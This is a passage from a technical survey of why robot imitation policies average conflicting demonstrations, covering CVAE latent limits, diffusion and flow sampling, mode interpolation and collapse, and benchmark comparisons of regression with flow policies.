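Datres and colleagues prove that if K modes are equally likely and the decoder always reproduces the correct one, z must contain at least log K nats of information about the action beyond what the observation provides. That is 0.69 nats for two modes, 1.39 for four and 2.77 for sixteen. The proof relies on the fact that processing can't create information. Information about which mode the driver chose reaches the decoder only through z, so z must contain at least as much of it as the decoder recovers. If the decoder is allowed to reproduce the wrong mode 10% of the time, the minimum falls to 0.37 nats for two modes and 0.95 for four.

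The weight β sets an upper limit. Let C be the loss of a model that ignores z, whose KL term is zero. A model trained to the best possible total loss can't do worse than C, so β times its KL term is at most C. The information in z is never more than the KL term, which gives

information in z ≤ C/β

Doubling β therefore halves the maximum information z can hold. If that maximum is below the amount needed, the model can't recover the modes reliably.

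Datres and colleagues tested the limits on simulated navigation tasks in which a policy plans a whole path from one image. In the task with two routes, C was 0.459, so recovering the right route 90% of the time requires β to be below 0.459/0.368 = 1.25. The policy lost the routes well before that:

| β | Information about the route (nats, maximum 0.69) | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 76.6% |
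| 0.01 | 0.69 | 96.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 90.1% |
| 0.31 | 0.11 | 17.4% |
| 0.62 and above | 0 | 0% |

With four routes, the ceiling was 0.365, but success had already fallen to zero at β = 0.04. Staying below the ceiling is therefore necessary but far from sufficient. The lower success at β = 0.001 in the table is probably due to a KL term that is too weak. The latent variable identified the route perfectly, but a weak KL term allows codes that the prior rarely produces.

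To choose β, Datres and colleagues first train a model with a small β that keeps the modes apart. They then calculate the β at which that model's total loss would equal C, and use half that value. This gave 0.125 for two routes and 0.014 for four. Every tested value below these met the 90% target. Monitoring the KL term during training also gives an early warning, because a run can't reach the target if the term settles below the information required.

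They warn that the default β of 10 in Zhao and colleagues' method is likely to produce policies with only one mode. They tested β only up to about 5, but the formula allows at most 0.05 nats at a β of 10 in the two-route task, which needs 0.37.

How far the warning applies to other robots depends on the scale of the reconstruction error. In the steering example, each nat of information lowers the squared error by at most about 2, so ignoring z is the best strategy at any β above about 2. If the same turns were recorded as −10 and +10 degrees, with the scatter scaled to match, the squared errors would be 100 times larger, so the limit would be about 200 and a β of 10 would be small. Zhao and colleagues report that the CVAE objective was essential for learning precise tasks from human demonstrations, which would be surprising if z had carried no information in their policies. Measuring the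 KL term in a trained policy would help settle whether z is ignored, since a value near zero means that z carries almost no information.

Another option is to change what the KL term penalizes. The standard term pulls the code for each recording toward the prior, which discourages separate codes for left and right. *Aggregate matching* instead compares the prior with the combined distribution of codes across all recordings, so separate clusters are not penalized as long as that distribution matches the prior. The 1/β limit no longer applies with aggregate matching.

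In Datres and colleagues' navigation tests, aggregate matching preserved more usable information, but that information was used less effectively when z came from the prior. When z came from the encoder, 72% of paths were valid with one version of aggregate matching, compared with 65% for the standard CVAE. When z came from the prior, the figures were 57% and 61%. A prior trained as a flow model did best at run time, with 64% valid paths. This prior still needs a decoder that can turn nearby values of z into very different actions. The same paper proves that a decoder that is too smooth can't cover many widely separated modes, and the next section explains this limit for diffusion and flow models.

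## Why diffusion and flow models can avoid averaging, and where they fail

Diffusion and flow models use the same squared-error loss that makes an ordinary network steer into the obstacle, but given the same view of the road, they can turn left on some runs and right on others. They still compute an average at every sampling step, but the later averages give almost all their weight to a single mode.

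### Training on noisy answers

Flow matching is the simpler method to write down. Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Matching Guide and Code*, describe a training loop with three steps:

1. Take a recorded answer a, draw noise z from a standard bell curve, and pick a time t between 0 and 1.
2. Mix the two: x = t·a + (1 − t)·z. At t = 0, x is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recorded answer.
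3. Give the network x and t, and train it with squared error to predict a − z, the velocity at which x travels from the noise to the answer.

A policy also receives the observation. To produce an answer, the model starts with x as fresh noise at t = 0 and repeatedly moves it a short way at the predicted velocity until t = 1.

Diffusion models mix noise and data in different proportions and usually predict z. Many also add a little fresh noise at each sampling step. But the predictions carry the same information, because x is known: an estimate of a fixes the estimate of z, and so of the velocity. The best velocity is

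(best estimate of a − x) / (1 − t)

A sampling step of size h therefore moves x a fraction h/(1 − t) of the way toward the current estimate of a. On the last step this fraction is 1, so the output is the final estimate.

### How repeated averages become a choice

Suppose the recorded angles are exactly −1 and +1, equally often. Squared error leads the network to return the conditional mean of a given x and t, which weights each recorded answer by how probable it is given x. Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, give the formula for any finite training set. With these two answers it becomes

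best estimate of a = tanh(t·x / (1 − t)²)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1 and equals 0 at 0. At t = 0 the estimate is 0 for every x, because pure noise carries no information about the side. As t approaches 1, the factor t/(1 − t)² grows without limit, so the estimate is close to −1 or +1 for almost every x.

A model that takes one step from t = 0 to t = 1 outputs its first estimate, 0, and the car crashes. With two equal steps, the first moves x from z to z/2. The estimate at t = 0.5 is then tanh(0.5 × (z/2) / 0.25) = tanh(z), and the second step moves x to that value. Starting points of z = 1 and z = −1 therefore end at 0.76 and −0.76.

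With four steps from z = 0.5, the successive estimates are 0, 0.17, 0.54 and 1.00. Every one is the correct average for its input. The weight on right turns rises from 50% to 58%, then 77%, then more than 99.9%, because x stays positive while the noise in it shrinks, which makes it stronger evidence of a right turn. The more steps the model takes, the fewer answers it leaves in the middle:

| Equal steps | Final angles between −0.5 and +0.5 | Slope of final angle against z, at z = 0 |
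|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 42% | 1 |
| 4 | 4% | 11 |
| 8 | 0.06% | 680 |

In the limit, positive starting noise always ends at +1 and negative starting noise at −1, which reproduces the drivers' even split. The starting noise plays the same role as the latent variable in the previous section, but the model can be trained without an encoder.

### Diffusion Policy

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied this procedure to robot actions. Given recent observations, the network learns with squared error to predict the noise added to a recorded chunk of future actions. At run time, the policy starts from a random chunk and removes the predicted noise step by step. The robot carries out part of the resulting chunk before the policy plans again. Chi and colleagues used 100 noise levels in training but only 10 denoising steps on the robot, which took 0.1 seconds on a desktop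 graphics card. The policy processes the camera images once per chunk, not at every denoising step.

The method avoids two difficulties of Implicit Behavioral Cloning, which scores candidate actions with an energy function. First, the denoising network learns only the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the action. The normalizing constant Z(o), which is impractical to compute, is the same for every action, so it drops out of this gradient. Second, the network gives a direction to move in from any starting action chunk, so the policy doesn't have to cover a high-dimensional space with random candidates.

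Chi and colleagues tested their Diffusion Policy on Push-T, the task of pushing a T-shaped block to a target, in a state where the robot could go around the block to the left or right. The policy took both routes over repeated runs but kept to one within each run. A mixture model and Implicit Behavioral Cloning favored one side, while a Behavior Transformer failed to commit to either. Across 15 tasks, Diffusion Policy improved on earlier methods by 46.9% on average. The next section, however, covers how much of such gains comes from representing several modes.

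### The part of the velocity error that no network can remove

Many pairs of noise and answer produce the same x, and each pair has a different velocity. Mei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Velocity Ambiguity Profiles*, split the loss at each time t into two parts:

loss(t) = ambiguity(t) + reducible error(t)

The first part is the Bayes loss for predicting the velocity at that time, and the second is the squared distance between the network's prediction and the best possible one.

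For answers at exactly −1 and +1, the ambiguity is the average of (1 − estimate²)/(1 − t)². It is 1.0 at t = 0, 1.6 at t = 0.25, 1.8 at t = 0.5 and 0.07 at t = 0.75. It rises at first, even though the side becomes easier to infer from x, because the same uncertainty about a implies a larger uncertainty about the velocity when less time remains. Adding back the drivers' 0.1 scatter introduces a within-mode part that grows toward 1 near the end, where x nearly determines the answer but contains little information about the noise.

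A flow model can therefore have a high training loss at t = 0.5 and still separate the modes perfectly. Engineers usually can't calculate the ambiguity for real data, so Mei and colleagues suggest subtracting the loss of the largest available training run from the model's loss at each time. Both losses include the same ambiguity, so it cancels.

They used a related estimate to train more often at the times with more reducible error. On numerical features extracted from small photographs, the velocity loss fell by 6.8% and the Fréchet distance between generated and real features fell by 23.6%. But a measure computed within each class of photograph didn't improve, and the generated features were less varied.

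### Do averaged velocities cause blur?

Cha, Yoo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training-Free Refinement of Flow Matching with Divergence-based Sampling* that conflicting velocities degrade samples. Where some training paths head for one mode and some for another, the network outputs the average of their velocities, which may point to the empty region between the modes. Samples that follow this average can drift into that region and come out blurry.

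Averaging velocities can't by itself put samples in the wrong places. Lipman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the exact averaged velocities carry the noise distribution to the data distribution. If 100 training paths cross a point at the same moment, with 75 moving right and 25 moving left at the same speed, the net flow is 50 to the right. A model that sends all 100 samples right at half that speed produces the same net flow. Because the net flow matches at every point, the density of samples changes in the same way. Individual samples take different routes from the training paths, but as a group they still end up matching the data distribution.

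Bertrand and colleagues point out that, with a finite training set, following the exact velocity field in small enough steps can produce only the training examples. A perfectly trained image model would therefore return sharp copies of its training photographs. They found that networks produced new images when the learned field failed to match the exact one, mainly around t = 0.15 and close to t = 1. The early error mattered more. When they followed the exact field up to t = 0.4 and the network's field afterward, the result was almost the same as the training image that the exact field alone would have reached.

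The remaining sources of harm are too few steps and an imperfectly learned field. The two-step model in the table above has an exact field but still puts 42% of its answers in the middle.

Cha and colleagues' own remedy offers some evidence about the second source. They prove that the ambiguity at any point can be calculated from the *divergence* of the exact velocity field, which measures how strongly nearby paths spread apart. With the mixing rule used here, for an answer made up of d numbers,

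ambiguity at x = [(1 − t) × divergence + d] / t

Before a sampling step, the method tries a small random shift of x and keeps it if the divergence, computed from the trained network, is lower. On a two-dimensional checkerboard pattern, this left fewer samples outside the squares. If the field were exact and the steps very small, the distribution would already be correct, and such shifts could only disturb it. In various settings, the method also did better than using the same computing time for extra steps, which suggests that errors in the learned field were part of the problem.

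### Giving the velocity a latent variable

Averaging velocities slows sampling even when the field is exact. The training paths are straight, but the sampling paths have to bend, and curved paths need more steps. In *Variational Rectified Flow Matching*, Guo and Schwing (2025) therefore add a latent variable that can indicate which of the conflicting velocities the network should predict. They train it as in a conditional variational autoencoder. At run time, the model draws the variable once from the prior and uses the same value at every step.

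In the steering example, if that variable identified the side exactly, the best estimate at t = 0 would be −1 or +1 instead of 0, and a single step would reach it. In practice, the prior may produce values the encoder rarely used, the same problem described in the previous section.

Guo and Schwing tested several versions on small photographs. With two sampling steps, the best version reduced the Fréchet Inception Distance from 167 to 105. With 1,000 steps, the best improvement was only from 3.64 to 3.58, as one would expect if the latent variable mainly compensates for having few steps. But on larger photographs, a model with 250 steps improved from 17.2 to 14.6, with almost no increase in the size of the network that predicts velocities. Compensating for few steps probably doesn't explain all of that gain, so the latent variable may also make the velocity field easier to learn.

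### Samples between the modes

Aithal and colleagues traced mode interpolation to error in the learned *score*, the slope of the noisy data's log-density. The model's estimate of the score is its predicted noise multiplied by a negative factor. For separate narrow modes, the true score changes abruptly between them late in sampling, but their network learned a smoother version. When they ran the same sampling procedure with the true score, no samples fell between the modes.

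In the steering example, the best estimate has to change abruptly near the middle. At t = 0.9, it rises from −0.76 to +0.76 as x goes from −0.011 to +0.011. At t = 0.99, the same rise happens over a range about a hundred times narrower. A network with a gentler slope outputs an intermediate value for every x near the middle, and a sample that is still near the middle late in the process may not have time to leave.

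Interpolated samples can look sharp. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on images that could contain a triangle in the first column, a square in the second and a pentagon in the third. Each shape was present half the time. About 5% of the generated images contained the same shape twice, for example two sharp squares, which never happened in the training images. The interpolation took place in the network's internal representation, where images with two squares fell between images with a square near the top and images with a square near the bottom. Extra fingers in generated images of hands may arise in a similar way.

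On a square grid of 25 narrow Gaussians, interpolation produced stray samples between adjacent modes but not between diagonal neighbors, which are farther apart. When Aithal and colleagues trained each new model only on the previous model's output, the stray samples multiplied, and by the twentieth generation the 25 modes had nearly merged into one.

Such samples can be recognized as they form. A normal sample's estimate of the final answer settles down well before the end, whereas an interpolated sample's estimate keeps changing. Aithal and colleagues measured the variance of the estimate over part of the sampling process and rejected samples above a threshold:

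| Data | Interpolated samples removed | Good samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three bell curves on a line | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 bell curves | 96% | 95% |
| Simple shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Photographs of hands | 80% | 81% |

For the shapes, filtering at these rates would cut the share of faulty images from 5% to about 0.3%, but would also discard nearly one image in ten. The result for hands is based on about 130 images that the researchers labeled themselves.

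In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation by deliberately smoothing the score. With data from three bell curves, they either penalized large network weights more heavily or reduced the amount of training data. Both changes smoothed the learned score and produced more samples between the modes. In photographs of hands, the error in the score correlated moderately with the number of faulty images (R² = 0.44).

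They also prove a lower limit on the density the model gives to a point outside the data. At a distance δ from the nearest dense region, the density is at least

C × exp(−S·δ − L·δ²/2)

where C is the lowest density at the edge of that region, S is the largest size of the score and L is the fastest rate at which it changes. A smoother score has a smaller L, which raises the limit. The limit also falls with distance, in line with the rarer interpolation Aithal and colleagues saw between widely separated curves.

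Bhosale and colleagues then added a training penalty for scores that change too slowly, which reduced faulty images by up to about 25%. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) also aims to correct the score between modes. Bhosale and colleagues report that another fix, which steers each sample toward a class chosen again at every step, caused mode collapse. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) notes that interpolation is not always an error, because users may want a combination of attributes that never occurs in the training data.

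### What a smooth map can't do

After training, a sampler that adds no further noise is a fixed map from starting noise to answers. Its *Lipschitz constant* L is the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance, so two noise values d apart give answers at most L·d apart. With the drivers' bell curves cut off as before, the gap between the left and right modes is 1.4. If L = 1.4, the band of noise that maps into this gap must be at least 1 unit wide, and every noise value in that band gives an answer between the modes.

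The map can place this band in different positions. If the band is centered on 0, 38% of the samples fall between the modes and 31% fall on each side. If it runs from 2 to 3, where noise is rare, only 2% fall between the modes, but just 0.1% reach the far mode. So the model can produce few bad answers only by nearly losing a mode. A map with L = 100 largely avoids this tradeoff, since a central band then contains only 0.6% of the samples. Taking several steps helps because their slopes multiply. In the table for −1 and +1, the slope at the center rises from 1 with two steps to about 680 with eight.

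Datres and colleagues prove a general version. Let Δ be the smallest distance between modes, and count a mode as represented if the policy chooses it with probability above τ. The number of represented modes is at most

1 + c(τ) × L/Δ, rounded down

where c(τ) = 2(√(2π)·|Φ⁻¹(τ)| + 1) / (√(2π)·τ) and Φ⁻¹(τ) is the point below which a standard bell curve has a share τ of its mass. For τ = 0.01, c is about 545, so the bound permits sixteen modes whenever L/Δ is at least 0.028.

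That is a very weak requirement, as their measurements on simulated navigation tasks show. They estimated L/Δ for a flow policy on each task, along with a *bridge fraction*, which measures how much of the noise between two modes leads to an invalid path:

| Task | Modes | Estimated L/Δ | Bridge fraction | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 7.9 | negligible | 100% |
| Sequential | 4 | 17.7 | negligible | 99% |
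| Radial | 16 | 2.63 | 0.46 | 47% |
| Corridor | 16 | 1.67 | 0.55 | 41% |

All four policies were far above the minimum needed to represent their modes. Those on the two hardest tasks covered all or nearly all of their modes, but failed because so many of their paths ran between modes. The comparison can't separate the effect of smoothness from that of task difficulty, because there were only four tasks and the tasks with the most modes also had the smoother maps. It does show that checking whether a policy covers every mode isn't enough to tell whether it will succeed.

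### When the policy keeps only one mode

In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that Diffusion Policy often loses modes altogether. They started the Push-T block half a turn from its target, so that clockwise and counterclockwise pushes were equally good. Half of every training batch mirrored the other half. They trained ten policies and ran each one 50 times. On average, 97.6% of a policy's runs went in its preferred direction, and eight of the ten policies never went the other way. The preferred direction differed between policies, so it didn't come from the geometry of the task.

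Chi and colleagues showed both modes on Push-T, but in a different state and with their best-performing checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues' ten training runs are better evidence of what usually happens when the choice is balanced.

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues calculated the exact conditional averages from the demonstrations and used them in the same sampler with the same number of steps. The sampler then produced both directions about equally often, so the number of steps wasn't the cause. Next, they shifted the noisy input along the line from one mode to the other and measured how far the estimated action moved. At the noise level where the modes begin to separate, the exact estimate moved by 4.29 and the trained network's estimate by only 0.24.

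A network with such a flat response returns nearly the same blend for noisy left turns and noisy right turns. Any small bias from training can then push almost every sample to the same side. The final actions are good, but the output shows mode collapse because the average inside the sampler does not separate into left and right turns.

Robot actions may be especially prone to this. Bertrand and colleagues found that for images made up of 3,072 numbers, the exact velocity already pointed almost entirely toward a single training image before t = 0.2. In two-dimensional data, it remained unclear for much longer which training example the velocity pointed toward. Chunks of robot actions contain far fewer numbers than images and lie closer together, so Zhang and colleagues argue that noisy versions of different modes overlap for much of the process.

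Standard training pairs action chunks with noise at random. The proposed remedy instead draws one noise sample per chunk in the batch, then matches samples to chunks so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible. In the steering example, this pairs left turns with negative noise and right turns with positive noise. The starting noise then indicates which way to turn, so the first estimate no longer has to be 0. The method needs no mode labels and leaves the sampler unchanged.

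After this change, the network's response range rose from 0.24 to 1.93, and the less common direction in Push-T rose from 2.4% of runs to 35%. The policies covered the target as well as before. Other tasks improved by different amounts:

| Task | Modes | Rarest mode, standard | Rarest mode, matched noise | Task score, standard | Task score, matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2 | 2.4% | 35.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
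| Stack Blocks | 2 | 3.3% | 20.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Place Bread | 2 | 4.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Place Shoe | 4 | 0% | 16.0% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Rotate QR Code | 4 | 0% | 11.1% | 86.7% | 73.3% |

(For the four-mode tasks, the rarest mode is the one that the standard policy never used.)

In Push-T, matching from the start of training gave a similar balance to matching from epoch 50 but covered 5 percentage points less of the target. Starting at epoch 100 kept coverage high, but the dominant direction grew to 77% of runs.

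Success is lower on the four-mode tasks partly because the policies hadn't fully learned the recovered modes. In Rotate QR Code, the policy succeeded in two of the five runs that used the recovered mode. On a real humanoid robot that could use either hand, the policy from standard training always used the same hand, while the policy from the new method used each hand half the time. With the new method, success fell from 75% to 60% when the robot put fruit on a plate and from 100% to 90% when it put a can in a bin. The comparison used one trained policy of each kind and 20 attempts per task, so these are differences of three attempts and two.

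## How often averaging is what limits robot policies

Diffusion and flow policies often outperform regression policies, which return a single action learned with squared or absolute error. The usual explanation is that regression averages the different modes in the demonstrations. *SmoLSTM* (2026), a paper on a compact robot model, gives this reason for using a flow model to produce actions. *X-DiffVLA* (2026) makes the same argument for models that control several kinds of robot. If the explanation is right, regression should do worse mainly on tasks where the demonstrations conflict.

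### Regression with the same network

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested this on 28 common benchmarks. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because the generative policies also had better networks. To remove that difference, they took the networks designed for flow policies, fixed the noise and time inputs at zero so that the output depended only on the observation, and trained them with squared error. They used three architectures for the single-task benchmarks. For LIBERO, a benchmark of 130 tasks with written instructions, they fine-tuned π0, a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and an instruction and returns robot actions.

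Flow beat regression by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, which required high precision. One was Tool-Hang, which involves a careful insertion. Push-T, often cited as a task with two modes, showed no substantial gap. Architecture usually mattered more than the choice between flow and regression, and on Tool-Hang, regression did best with a plain multilayer network. The main comparison uses the best architecture for each method, so an engineer who tries only one architecture may see a larger gap.

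Pan and colleagues then looked for multiple modes in the trained flow policies. They sampled repeatedly at moments when a choice seemed likely: when the T-shaped block in Push-T was placed symmetrically, at the start of a kitchen task with several possible first steps, and just before the insertion in Tool-Hang, where people pause for varying lengths of time. The samples formed a single cluster in each case, and in Push-T they all went to the same side.

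They also had the robot carry out the average of 64 sampled actions. In the steering example, the average of 64 samples from a policy that copied the drivers would almost always lie within 0.4 of straight ahead, so the car would crash. On the robot tasks, averaging made little difference:

| Task | Success with starting noise fixed at zero | Success with one random sample | Success with the average of 64 samples |
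|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Kitchen | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Tool-Hang | 78% | 80% | 76% |

Both tests examine the trained policy, not the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues found that Diffusion Policy usually keeps to one side in Push-T even when the demonstrations are evenly split, and a policy like that would give the same results in both tests. Regression matched flow on Push-T, which is better evidence that averaging did little harm there.

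In a third experiment, Pan and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations with recordings of a flow policy whose starting noise was always zero, so the same observation always led to the same action. Flow still beat regression, by 72% to 64%, compared with 78% to 58% on the original demonstrations. Multiple modes can't explain the remaining gap of 8 percentage points, but variation in the human demonstrations may account for the other 12 of the original 20 points. That variation includes ordinary noise as well as distinct modes. The gap may also have shrunk because another network's movements are easier for a network to learn than a person's.

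### Why conflicting demonstrations may not conflict in training

A policy trained with squared error averages different actions only if the training data contain them for the same observation, or for observations so similar that the network can't separate them. Pan and colleagues argue that this rarely happens in the benchmarks, because each observation consists of many numbers and there are few demonstrations. For example, dividing the range of each of 20 measurements in half gives about a million combinations, but 200 demonstrations of 400 steps supply only 80,000 observations, many of them from consecutive moments of the same attempt.

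Suppose each driver in the steering example approached the obstacle from a slightly different position. A flexible network can learn to go left from the positions where the recorded driver went left, and right from the others. It steers straight only in the narrow ranges where it switches between left and right. Cars that start in those ranges still crash, but most cars don't.

This also lets a regression policy behave in varied ways. In the kitchen simulation, the demonstrators completed the tasks in different orders. Over 1,000 runs, regression policies varied the order about as much as flow policies did, because small differences in the observations led to different actions. A policy can therefore complete a task in several ways without representing several modes for any one observation.

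Flow policies might have an advantage if their repeated steps let them switch more sharply between such cases. Pan and colleagues tested this by slightly disturbing the robot and measuring how much the policy's next action changed. Regression policies were more sensitive than flow policies in all five comparisons. Pan and colleagues also proved that, when the actions for each observation have a single, well-behaved mode, extra flow steps can't increase the action's sensitivity to the observation without limit.

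### A two-step regression policy that matches flow

To find out what does help, Pan and colleagues separated flow training into three parts: learning a distribution of actions, adding noise during training, and producing the action in several steps that each have their own training target. Their *minimal iterative policy* (MIP) drops the first part and keeps the other two. It uses one network twice:

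1. The network receives the observation and a zero in place of a draft action, and predicts the recorded action a.
2. The network receives the observation and a draft, and predicts a again. In training, the draft is 0.9a + 0.1z, where z is random noise. On the robot, it is 0.9 times the answer from step 1.

Both steps use squared error, and the robot adds no noise, so the same observation always gives the same action. MIP essentially matched flow across the benchmarks with two network evaluations instead of nine.

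Both remaining parts were needed for the advantage, since a one-step policy with noise did no better than regression and a two-step policy without noise did worse. Without noise, the second step can learn to divide the draft by 0.9, which copies any mistake in the first answer, rather than use the observation to correct the draft, as it has to when there is noise. Pan and colleagues give a similar explanation, that noise prepares the second step for the imperfect drafts it will receive.

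MIP doesn't solve mode averaging. In the steering example, if half the recorded angles are exactly −1 and half are exactly +1, the first answer is 0. The second step receives a draft of 0, which favors neither side, so the best answer is again 0. If 60% of drivers go right, the first answer is 0.2 and the draft is 0.18. The ideal second answer is then almost exactly +1, but 0.18 is more than seven standard deviations of the added noise from any draft the network is likely to see in training, so its actual answer could be anything. MIP's success on the benchmarks is therefore further evidence that the benchmarks seldom require a choice between modes.

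Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage of flow and MIP to *manifold adherence*. Regression, flow and MIP had about the same error on held-out demonstrations. But when the researchers disturbed the robot, flow and MIP predicted actions closer than regression's to combinations of the actions the expert took in nearby states. This could matter most in precise tasks, where an error in one direction ruins an insertion and an equal error in another direction is harmless. The researchers measured adherence only on Tool-Hang, and they say they don't know why repeated steps should have this effect.

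### Counting modes in robot datasets

Datres and colleagues examined the demonstrations themselves. Their estimator works in four steps:

1. Pick a moment in one demonstration and find similar robot states in other demonstrations of the same task, taking at most one from each.
2. Collect the next 10 or 30 actions from each match and compress them to two numbers.
3. Fit a mixture of bell curves to the states and actions together, then use it to estimate the distribution of actions at the chosen state. This separates real alternatives from differences that arise because the matched states aren't identical.
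4. Count the peaks that hold at least 2.5% of the probability.

On their own navigation tasks, which have 2, 4, 16 and 16 modes, the estimates were 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92. On five standard simulation datasets, they were close to 1:

| Dataset | Average modes, next 10 actions | Average modes, next 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| UR3 BlockPush | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
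| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Tissue grasping (real robot) | 1.47 | 2.27 |

Datres and colleagues designed the tissue-grasping task as a small demonstration with two distinct solutions. The number of distinct solutions counted rises with the horizon because two routes may start with the same few movements and separate later.

Averaging can still make a policy fail when the mean number of good options is near 1. If one moment in 20 is a fork with two equally good options and the rest have one, the mean is 1.05, but a policy that averages the two options could fail every time. Datres and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity may be concentrated at the start or at branching points. The estimate also depends on the radius within which states count as similar. For the next 30 kitchen actions, it was 1.00 with a radius of 0.3, 1.23 with 0.5 and 1.15 with 1.0. A small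 radius may leave too few matches to reveal a conflict, while a large one mixes states that require different actions.

The policies they trained are a more direct check. These are the results at the end of training, with a CVAE that has a learned prior as the third method:

| Benchmark | Regression | Flow | CVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, score out of 1 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Kitchen from robot state, tasks out of 4 | 2.76 | 2.53 | 3.06 |
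| Kitchen from images, tasks out of 4 | 0.53 | 2.33 | 0.94 |
| UR3 BlockPush, score out of 2 | 1.99 | 0.47 | 1.65 |
| LIBERO | 93.6% | 92.3% | 93.4% |
| Meta-World | 57.7% | 34.1% | 73.5% |

No method won consistently, and the gaps between methods don't follow the estimated number of modes. Some gaps reflect scores that dropped late in training. Flow fell from 1.61 to 0.47 on block pushing, and regression fell from 1.86 to 0.53 on kitchen images. Regression scored almost perfectly on block pushing, whereas Shafiullah and colleagues' older squared-error network never pushed both blocks into their squares in a related simulation. The newer regression policy used a transformer and predicted chunks of ten actions, which supports Pan and colleagues' view that weak networks made regression look worse than it is.

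### Where averaging does cause failure

On the tissue task, the regression policy failed in all 20 attempts. It steered between the two demonstrated grasps and took hold of a delicate region that it was supposed to avoid. The other policies did much better, though not always because they used both modes. In the table, an entropy of 1 bit means that a policy used the two modes equally often, and 0 means that it used only one or, for regression, the average of the two:

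| Policy | Successful grasps | Entropy of modes | Grasps of the forbidden region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0/20 | 0 | 20 |
| Flow | 19/20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| CVAE with learned prior | 17/20 | 0.88 | 2 |
| CVAE with a flow model as prior | 16/20 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Aggregate matching, MMD version | 13/20 | 0.98 | 3 |
| Aggregate matching, Sinkhorn version | 17/20 | 0 | 2 |

The Sinkhorn version collapsed to a single mode and still succeeded 85% of the time. The MMD version used both modes almost equally but succeeded only 65% of the time. Twenty attempts per policy are enough to distinguish the generative policies from regression, but not from one another.

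Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Consistency Policy*, found a similar pattern with two sampling methods for diffusion policies. On Push-T, the sampler that added fresh noise at each step used both sides and succeeded 69% of the time, while a deterministic sampler used one side and succeeded 74% of the time. On a task with several routes around obstacles, the success rates were 89% when using six routes and 100% when using one.

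Regression also scored zero on all four of Datres and colleagues' navigation tasks, including the two that flow policies usually completed. It planned paths between the valid routes.

These failures fit Pan and colleagues' results. In the navigation tasks, many demonstrations started from the same view and then took different routes, so nothing in the observation let the network tell them apart. Pan and colleagues show that when an expert acts in two ways in exactly the same state, regression predicts an action between the two. The benchmarks in which regression did well rarely contain such repeated conflicts.

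The navigation policies also carried out 60 actions without taking a new observation. Most robots replan sooner, and a small deviation to one side may then be enough to determine which way the robot goes. Datres and colleagues varied how often the robot replanned on Push-T, using chunks of 30 actions. When it replanned after five actions, regression scored 0.75 and flow 0.81. When it carried out all 30, regression fell to 0.33 and flow to 0.62. Replanning less often gives errors of every kind more time to grow, so averaging may not be the reason regression lost more.

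### Adding randomness only at decision points

If a task has only a few real forks, a policy may need randomness only there. Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, built a flow policy on this idea. Instead of starting each chunk from pure noise, MARS starts from a mixture:

starting point = (1 − w) × recent actions + w × noise

A small network outputs a separate w, between 0 and 1, for each part of the action. In the steering example, w should be near 0 on an open road, where the next action resembles the last few, and near 1 when the obstacle appears. Once the car has started to turn left, its recent actions show which way it is passing the obstacle, so w can fall again.

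Recent actions are usually closer to the next action than noise is, so training alone would push w toward 0. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues add a *diversity loss*. For each recorded moment, they find others with similar past actions and measure how much the next actions differ. The loss penalizes the policy if its starting points vary less than those next actions do. The policy also uses fewer sampling steps when w is small.

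On four real tasks with more than one solution, MARS had a success rate 16.67% higher on average than ordinary flow matching, and it used the modes about as evenly. It took about 5 milliseconds to produce an action chunk, compared with 28 for flow matching and 3 for a deterministic policy that always started from recent actions. In simulated tasks with several modes, the deterministic policy sometimes learned fastest and sometimes failed completely on the same task. In a navigation task, it often got stuck near an obstacle.

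That navigation task had four valid passages, and its results show that even a partial regression loss can distort the choice among them. Of 100 runs with ordinary flow matching, 20, 24, 29 and 24 went through the four passages. After Jia and colleagues added a loss on the distance between the final action and the recorded one, the counts were 10, 36, 40 and 4, which favored the two central passages. MARS reduces this loss wherever w is high.

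Randomness can also help when a task has only one strategy. On two such tasks, stacking cubes and picking them up, MARS learned faster than the deterministic policy. Jia and colleagues suggest that the noise helped it handle small variations in the demonstrations.

The method can count other variation as a choice between actions. Its diversity measure matches moments by their past actions, so two demonstrations with the same past movement but different object positions can count as a choice, even though the camera image shows which action is right. The extra noise would then be unnecessary, though it might do no harm. Jia and colleagues also built or chose their multimodal tasks to have clear alternatives, so the tests don't show how often robots face such choices in ordinary work.

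### Regression as a training aid in driving

Machado and Antonelo (2026), in *Diffusion-2BC*, compared regression and diffusion with a hybrid of the two. In the hybrid, one network extracts features from the image and passes them to both a diffusion policy and a regression output. The training loss is

α × regression loss + (1 − α) × diffusion loss

The regression output is used only in training, to help the shared network learn useful features more directly. When the policy runs, the diffusion part produces the action, so the robot never executes the average that regression learns.

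The first test required the policy to point to any one of several toy shapes in a picture. Averaging matters here because a point between two shapes usually lies on neither. The average distance from the nearest shape was 4.02 for regression, 0.68 for diffusion and 0.61 for the best hybrid.

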